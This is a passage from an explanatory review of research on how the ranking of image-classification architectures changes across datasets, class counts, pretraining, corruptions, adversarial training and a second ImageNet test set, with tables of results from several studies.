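The network shape that worked best also changed with the dataset. The next table shows how the networks' error rates correlate with their total depth and total width. A positive number means that deeper or wider networks tended to make more errors.

| Training data | Depth and error | Width and error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | −0.21 | −0.51 |
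| 100 classes | −0.02 | −0.56 |
| 10 classes | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| 5 classes | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| 2 classes | 0.43 | −0.18 |

Depth helps slightly and width helps a good deal with 1,000 classes, but with five or two classes, depth hurts and width matters less. The best depth also varies across datasets. The best ImageNet networks had at least 10 blocks in total, while the best networks for power lines, scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer. Wide networks do well on CIFAR-100, as they do on ImageNet, but so do shallow ones, which fits its middling correlation of 0.48 with ImageNet.

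The effects of depth and width are hard to separate because all 500 networks use about the same amount of computation. A deeper network therefore usually has to be narrower, so some of the harm that seems to come from depth may come from reduced width.

On the power-line, scene and CIFAR-100 datasets, the deeper networks also made more errors on their own training images. Overfitting, the obvious explanation for deep networks doing badly on small datasets, therefore doesn't account for these results. The deeper networks had learned the task less well, so the ranking may partly reflect which networks are easy to train.

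Removing classes also removes images, and ten ImageNet classes contain only about 13,000. As a control, Tuggener and colleagues built a version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each. Its ranking was slightly closer to the rankings on CIFAR-10 and the scene and power-line datasets than the full ImageNet ranking was, but the ten-class ranking was much closer. Tuggener and colleagues therefore attribute most of the change in ranking to the number of classes. The control is imperfect because a network can't learn much about a class from ten images, so the ranking may be noisy.

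Comparing each dataset with the ImageNet version closest to it in class count raised the average correlation from 0.19 to about 0.50. (The paper gives 0.51, slightly more than the average of its table.) All three negative correlations became positive, but the correlation was still only 0.19 for the scene dataset and 0.29 for the power-line dataset. Class count therefore explains the negative correlations but not most of the remaining disagreement.

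The short training is a weakness, because ten epochs is very little for ImageNet, where 90 is common. Tuggener and colleagues trained some networks for much longer on CIFAR-10 and on the scene and power-line datasets, and the ranking hardly changed, but they did not report the same check for ImageNet. Deeper networks may need more training, so the ImageNet ranking could be different after full training. The networks were also small by current standards.

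Pretraining weakens the result further. When Tuggener and colleagues started the same architectures from ImageNet weights, the correlations with ImageNet rose most where pretraining reduced errors most. The correlation for the scene dataset rose substantially. The power-line correlation rose only to around zero, because almost all the networks now did very well on that dataset. Pretraining reduced errors less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and their correlations changed little. The strongest reversals in this study therefore occurred when networks were trained from scratch, which people with few labeled images can usually avoid.

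### Nineteen pretrained models on six practical tasks

Even pretrained models don't always rank the same on other datasets as they do on ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to recent convolutional networks and vision transformers, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. For every model and dataset, they tried three training procedures with many learning rates and strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the best result. This largely answers the objection that one shared recipe suits some architectures better than others.

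The tasks use different scores, and higher is better on all of them. The camera-trap, cassava-leaf and satellite-image tasks use accuracy. The retina score, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with clinicians' grades of eye disease and penalizes large disagreements most. The protein score, macro F1, accounts for both missed and false detections and gives each protein class equal weight. The melanoma score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher risk score than a random benign one.

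| Network | ImageNet (%) | Camera traps (%) | Retinas | Proteins | Melanoma | Cassava (%) | Satellite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 63.6 | 0.884 | 0.385 | 0.928 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 73.4 | 75.9 | 0.929 | 0.679 | 0.953 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 0.922 | 0.672 | 0.952 | 87.8 | 99.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 0.917 | 0.688 | 0.948 | 87.8 | 98.9 |
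| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 78.5 | 0.930 | 0.699 | 0.963 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 0.921 | 0.695 | 0.955 | 88.4 | 98.7 |

VGG-16 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but scores higher on five of the six practical tasks. Inception-ResNet-v2 scores well above both on ImageNet but below both on the camera-trap, retina and melanoma tasks. Most of the margins are small. VGG-16's lead on cassava is 0.7 points, but with 4,279 images, sampling error alone is about one point either way. The two-point lead on camera traps is more reliable because that test set has over 15,000 images, though many are successive frames of the same animal.

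These results are the best evidence so far that VGG's good performance outside ImageNet is not just an accident of training settings. They also suggest that its true advantage in clean accuracy is small. In the medical comparison by Di Salvo and colleagues, which used the same settings for every architecture, VGG-16 led ResNet-50 by five points on clean images, but the gap between the two is much smaller in every task scored by accuracy here.

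To measure progress since VGG, Fang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores on each task of the models above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each point gained on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. It was 0.29 for proteins and 0.11 for camera traps. For the other four tasks it was 0.05 or less, so a gain of ten points on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of at most half a point on the task.

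A flat line could mean either that the improvements made for ImageNet do not help with the new task, or that the task is so easy that even a mediocre model gets close to the best possible score. Fang and colleagues give handwritten digits as an example of an easy task, because a weak ImageNet model already reaches 99% on them. To tell the two explanations apart, they needed to know whether anyone had done clearly better by other means, so they chose four datasets from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. The leading entries there show what careful specialists can achieve.

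Scores on the retina task could still improve considerably. On the competition's hidden test images, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as rotation and altered colors) raised the ResNet-50 score from 0.867 to 0.900. In another comparison, which used augmentation, larger images and more training data, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet-v2 both scored 0.896 and ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winning team's combination of models scored 0.936, and a single Inception-ResNet-v2 from that team scored 0.927. The two Inception-ResNet-v2 scores therefore differed by 0.031, about five times the difference between the highest and lowest scores of the three architectures.

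The winning team also had 88,702 extra images from an earlier competition, so its score does not prove that a better architecture could have reached the same result without them. The gain from augmentation is clearer evidence because it required no new photographs.

On cassava leaves, the winning team's EfficientNet-B4, MobileNet and vision transformer scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% separately and 91.3% combined, so the individual models had not reached the highest accuracy possible on that task. On the satellite task, they probably had. Every model above 60% on ImageNet scored more than 98.5%, so the flat relationship between ImageNet accuracy and satellite accuracy is very weak evidence about transfer.

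The choice of metric can also affect whether progress is visible. On the melanoma dataset, the ranking by accuracy is closer to the ImageNet ranking than the ranking by AUC is. Only 8.8% of the images are malignant, so a program that labels every image benign would be about 91% accurate, and Fang and colleagues consider AUC the better measure.

### Medical images and shared training settings

In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2025) tested ten pretrained models on clean images from the 12 medical datasets that MedMNIST-C later corrupts. They used images of 28, 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side and averaged the results of three runs.

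With the whole network fine-tuned on 224-pixel images, DenseNet-121 had the highest average accuracy, at 87.1%. VGG-16 followed at 86.7%, ahead of ResNet-18 at 86.2% and the ImageNet-trained vision transformer at 86.1%. EfficientNet-B4 came last at 82.4%, although it was the most accurate of Fang and colleagues' ImageNet models. VGG-16 led ResNet-18 by only half a point, much less than its five-point lead over ResNet-50 in MedMNIST-C. The two benchmarks calculate accuracy differently, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that something went wrong with ResNet-50 in particular.

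The 2024 preprint of the same paper gives results for separate datasets, with the standard deviation over the three runs. These are some of the accuracies for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning:

| Dataset and image size | VGG-16 (%) | ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 28 pixels | 94.9 ± 0.5 | 91.9 ± 0.4 |
| Blood cells, 224 pixels | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.9 ± 0.1 |
| Skin lesions, 28 pixels | 76.6 ± 0.3 | 73.4 ± 0.6 |
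| Skin lesions, 224 pixels | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 82.3 ± 0.4 |
| Retinal scans, 224 pixels | 90.3 ± 2.6 | 85.1 ± 1.1 |
| Breast ultrasound, 224 pixels | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 87.2 ± 0.5 |

VGG is clearly better than ResNet on the small blood-cell and skin images. On the large versions, ResNet leads, but by less than the variation between runs, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Among the large images in the table, VGG has a substantial lead only on the retinal scans. Its lead on the breast test set amounts to little more than one image out of 156. Whether VGG beats ResNet on medical images therefore depends on the dataset and even on how much the images have been shrunk.

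The ranking also depends on how much of the network the experimenter trains. Doerrich and colleagues tested the same architectures on the same images with a second method, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged and gives each image the most common label among the 11 training images with the most similar features. VGG-16 fell from second place to ninth at 224 pixels, and ResNet-18 overtook it by almost three points. A transformer pretrained without labels by a method called DINO rose from sixth after full fine-tuning to first, at 81.9%.

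The ranking of newer designs can also reverse between datasets when the networks share training settings. In *Which Backbone to Use*, Jeevan and Sethi (2024) fine-tuned 11 pretrained networks of at most 30 million weights on 20 datasets, with a common starting learning rate. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 83.4% and ResNet-50 75.3%. On breast tissue slides, ResNet-50 averaged 98.8% over four magnifications and ConvNeXt 90.8%, while Swin scored lower than both.

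Jeevan and Sethi go too far in advising people who work with medical images to avoid ConvNeXt and Swin. When Fang and colleagues tuned each network separately, ConvNeXt-Tiny ranked first of 19 on retina and melanoma images and second on protein images. Tissue slides may differ from these images, but a learning rate that suits ResNet and not ConvNeXt would produce the same reversal. Jeevan and Sethi also report only the best of three runs, so readers can't tell how often training failed.

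### Web photographs, where the order mostly holds

An earlier study had found ImageNet to be an excellent guide. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks, among them several Inceptions and ResNets but no VGG, on 12 datasets of such things as food, birds, cars, textures and pets. Their ImageNet accuracies ran from 71.6% to 80.8%. To put easy and hard datasets on a common scale, Kornblith and colleagues converted each accuracy p to its log odds:

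log(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, a gain in accuracy from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%, because it halves the errors. Across networks, the Pearson correlation between average log odds on the 12 datasets and log odds on ImageNet was 0.99 when only a simple classifier was trained on the unchanged network's features, and 0.96 when the whole network was fine-tuned.

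The near-perfect correlation for unchanged networks depended on how they had been trained. Kornblith and colleagues retrained all 16 on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used publicly available weights instead, the correlation was low and not statistically significant, and ResNets and DenseNets did better than expected from their ImageNet scores. The main reason was a set of options commonly used to train Inception networks. One of them, label smoothing, trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. These options changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst architectures. Fine-tuning the whole network made the options matter much less.

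Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.55. It was 0.86 for the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29 for the seven smaller ones, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. This partly agrees with Tuggener and colleagues' result, because both studies find that ImageNet is a much less reliable guide when networks start from random weights.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found that the order of architectures was stable even without pretraining. They built a dataset about the scale of ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each of 1,000 classes, but used only classes that ImageNet lacks. They selected the images from a huge web collection by matching captions to dictionary definitions, without human checks of the labels. The dataset is much noisier than ImageNet, and the best network reached about 50% accuracy on it, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

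Six convolutional architectures trained from random weights on the new dataset ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. From worst to best, they were AlexNet, VGG-19, DenseNet-161, ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-Large and EfficientNetV2-Large. The improvements over AlexNet were also proportionally similar on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 the top two swapped places, but their margins of error overlapped.

Salaudeen and Hardt fixed their tuning rules in advance to avoid adjusting a disappointing network until it reached its expected place in the ImageNet order. All the networks drew on the same short list of settings and had the same number of training runs, and the list could grow only if a network failed to train at all. These rules make the agreement with the ImageNet order more convincing, although they may have left some networks performing below their best.

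### Data source, class count, pretraining and tuning

Fang and colleagues think their result differs from Kornblith and colleagues' because the images came from different sources. All 12 datasets in the earlier study came mostly or entirely from the web, as ImageNet did, while Fang and colleagues' datasets came from cameras, clinics and satellites. ImageNot also consists of web images, so its stable order fits this explanation and does not contradict the results on practical tasks.

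The two fine-tuning studies can usefully be compared because both started from ImageNet weights, tuned each network, and used similarly sized training sets. Fang and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their own method and again found a strong correlation with ImageNet. Because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, they concluded that a small number of classes was not the main reason for their flat results.

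A difference in the statistics exaggerates the contrast. The 0.96 is a correlation with an average over 12 datasets, which partly cancels out chance variation in a network's results on single datasets. Fang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each task. Their slopes also measure something different from the earlier correlations, because a slope can be tiny even when the order is perfectly stable, if every better network gains only a little. But the CIFAR-10 replication suggests that these statistical differences don't fully explain the contrast.

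Image source doesn't explain some other cases well. Tuggener and colleagues' insect dataset gave almost the same ranking as ImageNet, even though the insects came from a museum collection. The ranking on CIFAR-10 was less similar, although its images came from the web. Visual similarity to ImageNet is no better as an explanation. Fang and colleagues measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet using features extracted by an Inception network. The protein images were the farthest away, yet results on them improved the most with better ImageNet models. The aircraft photographs from the earlier study were farther away than the camera-trap images.

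The range of architectures probably explains why CIFAR-10 gave such different results without pretraining. Salaudeen and Hardt compared six landmark architectures from a decade, with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 85%. Tuggener and colleagues compared 500 related architectures with nearly equal computing needs. A change of dataset that reorders architectures with similar accuracy may still leave AlexNet last. Fang and colleagues' results show the same effect. Over all 19 models, the Spearman correlations between ImageNet and the six tasks are between 0.30 and 0.77. Among the models above 70% on ImageNet, the Pearson correlations are only 0.05 to 0.44. The two coefficients measure correlation differently, but leaving out the weakest models clearly removes much of the agreement.

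Of the proposed causes of ranking changes, the number of classes has the best experimental support, because Tuggener and colleagues varied it while taking the photographs from the same source. But they tested only small networks trained briefly from random weights, and they used only one random selection of classes for each class count. Two classes that are easy to tell apart could produce a different ranking from two similar ones.

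Pretraining on ImageNet tends to make the ranking on a new task more like the ImageNet ranking, because a network that learned more from ImageNet starts with better features. The effect is stronger when those features are more useful for the new task. That would explain why the scene ranking moved toward ImageNet's after pretraining, while the retina ranking in Fang and colleagues' study stayed nearly unrelated to it.

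For four of the six practical tasks, a model's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. On cassava leaves, for instance, the correlation was 0.89 with the other tasks and 0.52 with ImageNet. The exceptions were melanoma and the nearly solved satellite task. The order therefore does not change at random between practical datasets, although nobody has yet identified the property these tasks share.

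### The order on distorted images

Salaudeen and Hardt also ran a small direct test of robustness. They tested the networks they had trained on ImageNot and CIFAR-10, and the public ImageNet models, on each dataset's test images altered in 16 ways, including blur, rotation, inverted colors and changed contrast. The six architectures kept the same order on all three datasets when their results were averaged over the altered and original images.

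The ranking varied more between alterations on ImageNot and CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which Salaudeen and Hardt suspect was due to their limited tuning. Some of the alterations, such as a horizontal flip, are also much milder than the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and the architectures were ranked by their accuracy on the altered images. Their accuracies on clean images were so far apart that one would expect a stable ranking on altered images even if they all lost similar amounts of accuracy. The test shows that an architecture can keep a large lead under both a change of dataset and moderate distortion, but it is too coarse to determine whether VGG or ResNet loses less accuracy.

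## How the kind of perturbation and the training method change the order

A robustness ranking depends on the perturbations in the test images and on how the networks were trained. Both often change along with the dataset, and either can cause a reversal that seems to come from the new images.

### Different mixtures of the same corruptions

Every domain has its own mixture of disturbances. Road cameras have to deal with fog and motion blur, for example, while tissue slides have air bubbles and pen marks. Suppose architecture A copes better with noise and architecture B with blur, and that their accuracies on noisy and on blurred images are the same in two domains. The domains differ only in how common each corruption is:

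| Architecture | Noisy images (%) | Blurred images (%) | Domain with 80% noisy, 20% blurred (%) | Domain with 20% noisy, 80% blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 66 | 54 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 61 | 64 |

A's accuracy is 70% on noisy images and 50% on the rest, while B's is 60% and 65%. If w is the share of noisy images, A's overall accuracy is 70w + 50(1 − w) and B's is 60w + 65(1 − w), so A leads whenever w is above 0.6.

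Changing the mixture of corruptions can reverse the order only if each architecture beats the other on at least one corruption. The mixture is therefore unlikely to explain why VGG did better than ResNet-50 on medical images. ResNet-50 did better than VGG-19 on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and VGG-16 did better than ResNet-50 in all five groups of medical corruptions, so changing the proportions within either benchmark would probably leave the same network ahead.

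### Every network in one search space

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201 to find out how often architectures have different strengths. NAS-Bench-201 is a search space, a fixed set of designs from which a program can pick the best. Each network repeats one small block with six connections, and each connection can be a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, an averaging step, a plain copy or nothing. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct networks.

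Jung and colleagues used networks already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a smaller version of ImageNet with 120 classes. All the networks were trained the same way, without any special protection against corruptions or attacks. The researchers ranked them under each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, and found that the rankings were mostly uncorrelated. The mixture of corruptions could therefore easily determine which network in this search space ranks highest.

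An even mixture of all 15 corruptions is more predictable, because average accuracy over them rises fairly steadily with clean accuracy. When Jung and colleagues searched only for high clean accuracy, the networks they found averaged 56.9% on CIFAR-10-C, close to the 58.6% of the best network in the search space. Clean accuracy was a very poor guide to robustness under attack, however. Under a strong iterative attack that could change each color value by at most 1/255 of its range, the same networks averaged only 18.7%, while the best network reached 54.0%.

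Network size doesn't explain these differences. Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, mean accuracy under attack ranged from about 20% to 41%. Most of the 20 best had convolutions in sequence, and none had a single convolution connecting the block's input directly to its output. Jung and colleagues suggest, as a first observation, that stacking convolutions this way may improve robustness.

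Jung and colleagues also compared the rankings under attack across the three datasets. For single-step FGSM, the rankings were positively correlated. For the multi-step attacks, the correlations were close to zero or negative, so a network that resisted a strong attack on one dataset was no more likely than others to resist it on another. This is more direct evidence of reversals than any comparison of VGG with ResNet, because the training scheme and the attacks were the same throughout. They did not make the same comparison for corruptions, although their public data on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C would allow it.

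### The same networks after adversarial training

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, retrained all 6,466 architectures to resist attacks. They used adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then trains the network on the altered versions. The attack was seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a form of iterative FGSM, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained each architecture three times on each of the same three datasets, producing about 58,000 networks.

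After this training, the robustness rankings agreed closely across the datasets. Wu and colleagues show the agreement in a graph without giving a coefficient, but it clearly differs from the near-zero and negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found for the same architectures and datasets under multi-step attacks. Whether a robustness ranking carries over from one dataset to another can therefore depend on how the networks were trained.

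Wu and colleagues also compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of Jung and colleagues. The table gives Spearman correlations, with attacks limited to 8/255:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary and adversarial training | 0.977 |
| Accuracy under FGSM, ordinary and adversarial training | 0.931 |
| Accuracy under PGD, ordinary and adversarial training | 0.382 |
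| Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, both after ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, both after adversarial training | 0.985 |

Changing the training method barely affected the order on clean images but greatly changed the order under PGD. One likely reason is that the attack was too strong for the ordinary networks. Those that Jung and colleagues found by searching for clean accuracy scored only about 41% under PGD at a limit of 1/255. At 8/255, many probably got almost every image wrong, so their order is weak evidence about their designs. The same problem may have lowered the correlations between datasets in the earlier study.

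The high correlations after adversarial training also need some caution, because the search space contains many poor designs, which are easy to rank below good ones on any dataset. Accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranges from roughly 40% to 70%. Wu and colleagues note that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker networks but less well among the best. The disagreement at the top makes little practical difference, though. A search for high clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% under PGD, while a search for high PGD accuracy reached 48.1%.

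The three datasets are a weak test of transfer between domains. All three contain small photographs of everyday things. The images are 32 by 32 pixels in the two CIFAR sets and 16 by 16 in the reduced ImageNet. The datasets differ in the number of classes, but not much in how people took the pictures or in what the network must recognize. Fine texture, which can matter a lot in a tissue slide or an X-ray, mostly disappears at 16 by 16 pixels. The attacks and training settings were also the same for all three. A ranking that holds under these conditions might still change on medical images.

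Adversarial training also made the rankings under most corruptions similar. On the most severe images in CIFAR-10-C, the rankings under 14 of the 15 corruptions each had a correlation of at least 0.916 with the ranking under a weaker PGD attack. These correlations imply that any two of the 14 rankings have a correlation of at least about 0.74 with each other. Changing the proportions of these 14 corruptions would therefore rarely reorder networks that are far apart in the ranking.

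Reduced contrast was the exception, at −0.56. The networks did badly on it at this severity, so the negative figure may partly reflect differences between low scores. Still, the network that best resists attacks may not do best on low-contrast images.

Fog also reduces contrast, and it can reverse the usual benefit of adversarial training. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard and collection of downloadable models, reports results for four models on 1,000 very foggy CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training still improves accuracy when averaged over all corruptions. The best training method, like the best architecture, can therefore depend on the mix of corruptions.

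### The leading architectures for each kind of noise

Large modern networks also rank differently on different kinds of noise. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 well-known architectures on ImageNet with matching settings and listed the five best for each kind of test:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M | ResNet-152 | Swin-B |
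| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-B | ViT-B/16 | ViTAE-T |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | RepVGG-B3 |
| ImageNet-S | EfficientNet-B4 | DenseNet-201 | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNet-152 |

AutoAttack combines four strong adversarial attacks. ImageNet-S contains the small differences between images decoded or resized by different software methods. The five most robust networks under AutoAttack are all vision transformers, while the top five on ImageNet-C are all convolutional. Roy and colleagues had seen a similar conflict among older networks, where VGG did well under noise but badly under attack.

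Three of the leaders on ImageNet-C are also among the five most accurate networks on clean images, so general accuracy may explain much of their high ranking. The comparison did not include the original VGG or Inception, though RepVGG is a later design in the style of VGG.

The ranking also depends on the training settings that the networks share. Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training made transformers more robust to every kind of noise they tested. Their ranking under attack therefore applies to networks without adversarial training, and it might change if all the networks were trained that way.

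### One architecture with several fine-tuning methods

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested how much the training method matters when networks start from pretrained weights. It covers six small datasets and 40 pretrained networks built on 19 architectures. Five of the datasets contain photographs of objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, and the sixth contains satellite images. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for every combination of network, dataset and training method.

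They compared two versions of adversarial training. The classic version minimizes the error on the attacked image x′. The other, TRADES, minimizes the error on the original image x plus a penalty if the attack changes the network's prediction:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the usual measure of error for the correct label y, KL measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and β, which was 1 in this study, sets the weight of the penalty.

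The tests used clean images, three types of attack and a mixture of common corruptions. With six datasets, that gives 30 tests. The study ranked all 80 combinations of network and loss on each test and added up the ranking points. These are some of the overall ranks, with average accuracy over the 30 tests:

| Network | Pretraining | Fine-tuning loss | Rank after 50 epochs | Average accuracy (%) | Rank after 5 epochs | Average accuracy (%) |
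|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Ordinary | TRADES | 1 | 66.0 | 57 | 19.3 |
| CoaT-Tiny | Ordinary | TRADES | 18 | 52.8 | 51 | 10.3 |
| CoaT-Tiny | Ordinary | Classic | 62 | 20.1 | 74 | 2.7 |
| Swin-Tiny | Ordinary | TRADES | 39 | 33.3 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Swin-Tiny | Ordinary | Classic | 47 | 34.4 | 66 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Adversarial | TRADES | 26 | 49.0 | 1 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | Classic | 36 | 39.3 | 2 | 22.0 |
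| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | Classic | 64 | 26.3 | 75 | 5.2 |

CoaT-Tiny combines convolution with the attention mechanism of transformers, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer. CoaT-Tiny leads Swin-Tiny by almost 20 points after 50 epochs with TRADES, but trails it by 14 with the classic loss. The pretraining data, the datasets and the tests are the same, so the choice of loss reverses the order. CoaT-Tiny may have trained badly with the classic loss, since each configuration had only 140 minutes of computing time for tuning. An evaluator who had tried only that loss could not have determined whether the poor result came from the architecture or from its training.

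The ranking also depends on the pretraining and the length of training. ConvNeXt-Base with ordinary pretraining ranks first after 50 epochs but 57th after five, when adversarially pretrained networks take the top four places. These networks already have some resistance to attack, so they need less training to do well. With full fine-tuning, the networks with ordinary pretraining have time to catch up, and the best adversarially pretrained network ranks ninth.

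Part of ConvNeXt-Base's fall comes from the study's method of adding up ranks across tests, which gives no extra credit for winning a test by a large margin. After five epochs, ConvNeXt-Tiny ranks first by this method. By average accuracy, it is fifth and ConvNeXt-Base is sixth, less than a point behind. ConvNeXt-Base must therefore have done well on some tests and poorly on many others.

Within each dataset, the rankings on clean images, under the attacks and under the corruptions agreed fairly well after 50 epochs, with an average correlation of 0.80. The average was 0.85 among large networks but only 0.61 among small ones, which suggests that any single robustness test is less reliable for choosing a small network. The true agreement may be lower, because the calculation ignores minus signs and therefore treats an exactly reversed ranking as perfect agreement.

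A convolutional network came first on all six datasets, including the satellite images. In the lists by Tang and colleagues, by contrast, transformers led under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning may be one reason for the difference. The result shows that one family can keep the lead in a new domain when every network is carefully tuned, although the order below first place may still have changed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives no correlation between the rankings on different datasets.

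### Optimizers, augmentation and training data

The optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights, can favor one type of architecture. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares several optimizers on corrupted data. Stochastic gradient descent gave better results than the popular Adam on a convolutional network but worse results on a transformer. Muon, a newer optimizer, was best for a small vision transformer under noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions alike. An evaluator who trains every network with Adam to be fair therefore puts the convolutional ones at a disadvantage.

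The best way to use additional training examples can also depend on the architecture. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) used two methods to retrain ten networks that classify point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space. One method added rotated, noisy and partly hidden versions of the training objects. The other also added a loss term meant to keep the network's output stable across these versions. The better method varied by architecture. For the network RISurConv, the extra term raised accuracy on corrupted objects from 52.9% to 60.9%. These results come from only one training run per network and method, and point clouds are not photographs, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to image classifiers.

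Published models are also hard to compare because they were trained on different amounts of data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including robustness, and found that the size of the training dataset had a major influence on most of these qualities. When a new architecture is trained on a larger dataset, its improvement on a leaderboard may come from the data rather than the architecture.

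### Decoding and resizing

Image preprocessing can change a robustness ranking. ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224 pixels, the input size for many networks. Until May 2022, RobustBench's evaluation code still enlarged them to 256 by 256 and then cropped them to the central 224 by 224. When the maintainers removed this step, the order of the top two entries changed.

The unnecessary step cut off about 23% of each picture's area and enlarged the rest by a seventh. Enlarging also blends neighboring pixels, which can soften noise and add a little blur. This could help a network that handles blur well and noise poorly, but hurt another. The maintainers' note doesn't give the margin between the two entries, so the effect may have been small.

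Images from different sources rarely have the same size, so changing the dataset can also change how images are resized, which is easy to overlook. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, resizing made the blur wider for Inception than for ResNet. Resizing can also change the strength of noise, because shrinking an image partly averages out noise that was added beforehand, while noise added afterward stays at full strength.

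## Testing trained models on naturally shifted data

Corruptions and attacks are artificial, so a ranking based on them may not predict well how models will rank on photographs from a new camera or another hospital. A more direct check is to test trained models on separately collected images. The first large studies of this kind found that the order of models barely changed, but later ones found many exceptions.

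### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them against the labels. This set is ImageNet-V2. They then tested 66 existing models on it. These are some of the results:

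| Network | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but few models changed rank. The former leader dropped to third, but the top three models' accuracies all round to 72.2%, so this change means little. ResNet, Inception and VGG kept their order. A ResNet also stayed just ahead of a VGG on CIFAR-10.

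A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Because the slope is above 1, more accurate models lost slightly fewer points. This counts against the idea that accuracy dropped because developers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. If they had, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

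Recht and colleagues think the new images are simply harder. To test this, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images by the share of workers who had picked each one as an example of its class. With the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. With images that at least 70% had picked, it was 3.2 points lower, and with a mix of shares like the original's, it was 11.8 points lower. On all three sets, the models' accuracy was close to a linear function of their accuracy on the original test set.

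They also give a simple mathematical model in which the order cannot change. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a single skill level s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Averaged over all images,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

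A new test set changes μ and σ, but these are the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the higher skill s always has the higher accuracy. The ranking could reverse only if a classifier's skill differed between kinds of image. Recht and colleagues offer the model only to illustrate how a line could arise.

### Accuracy on a line

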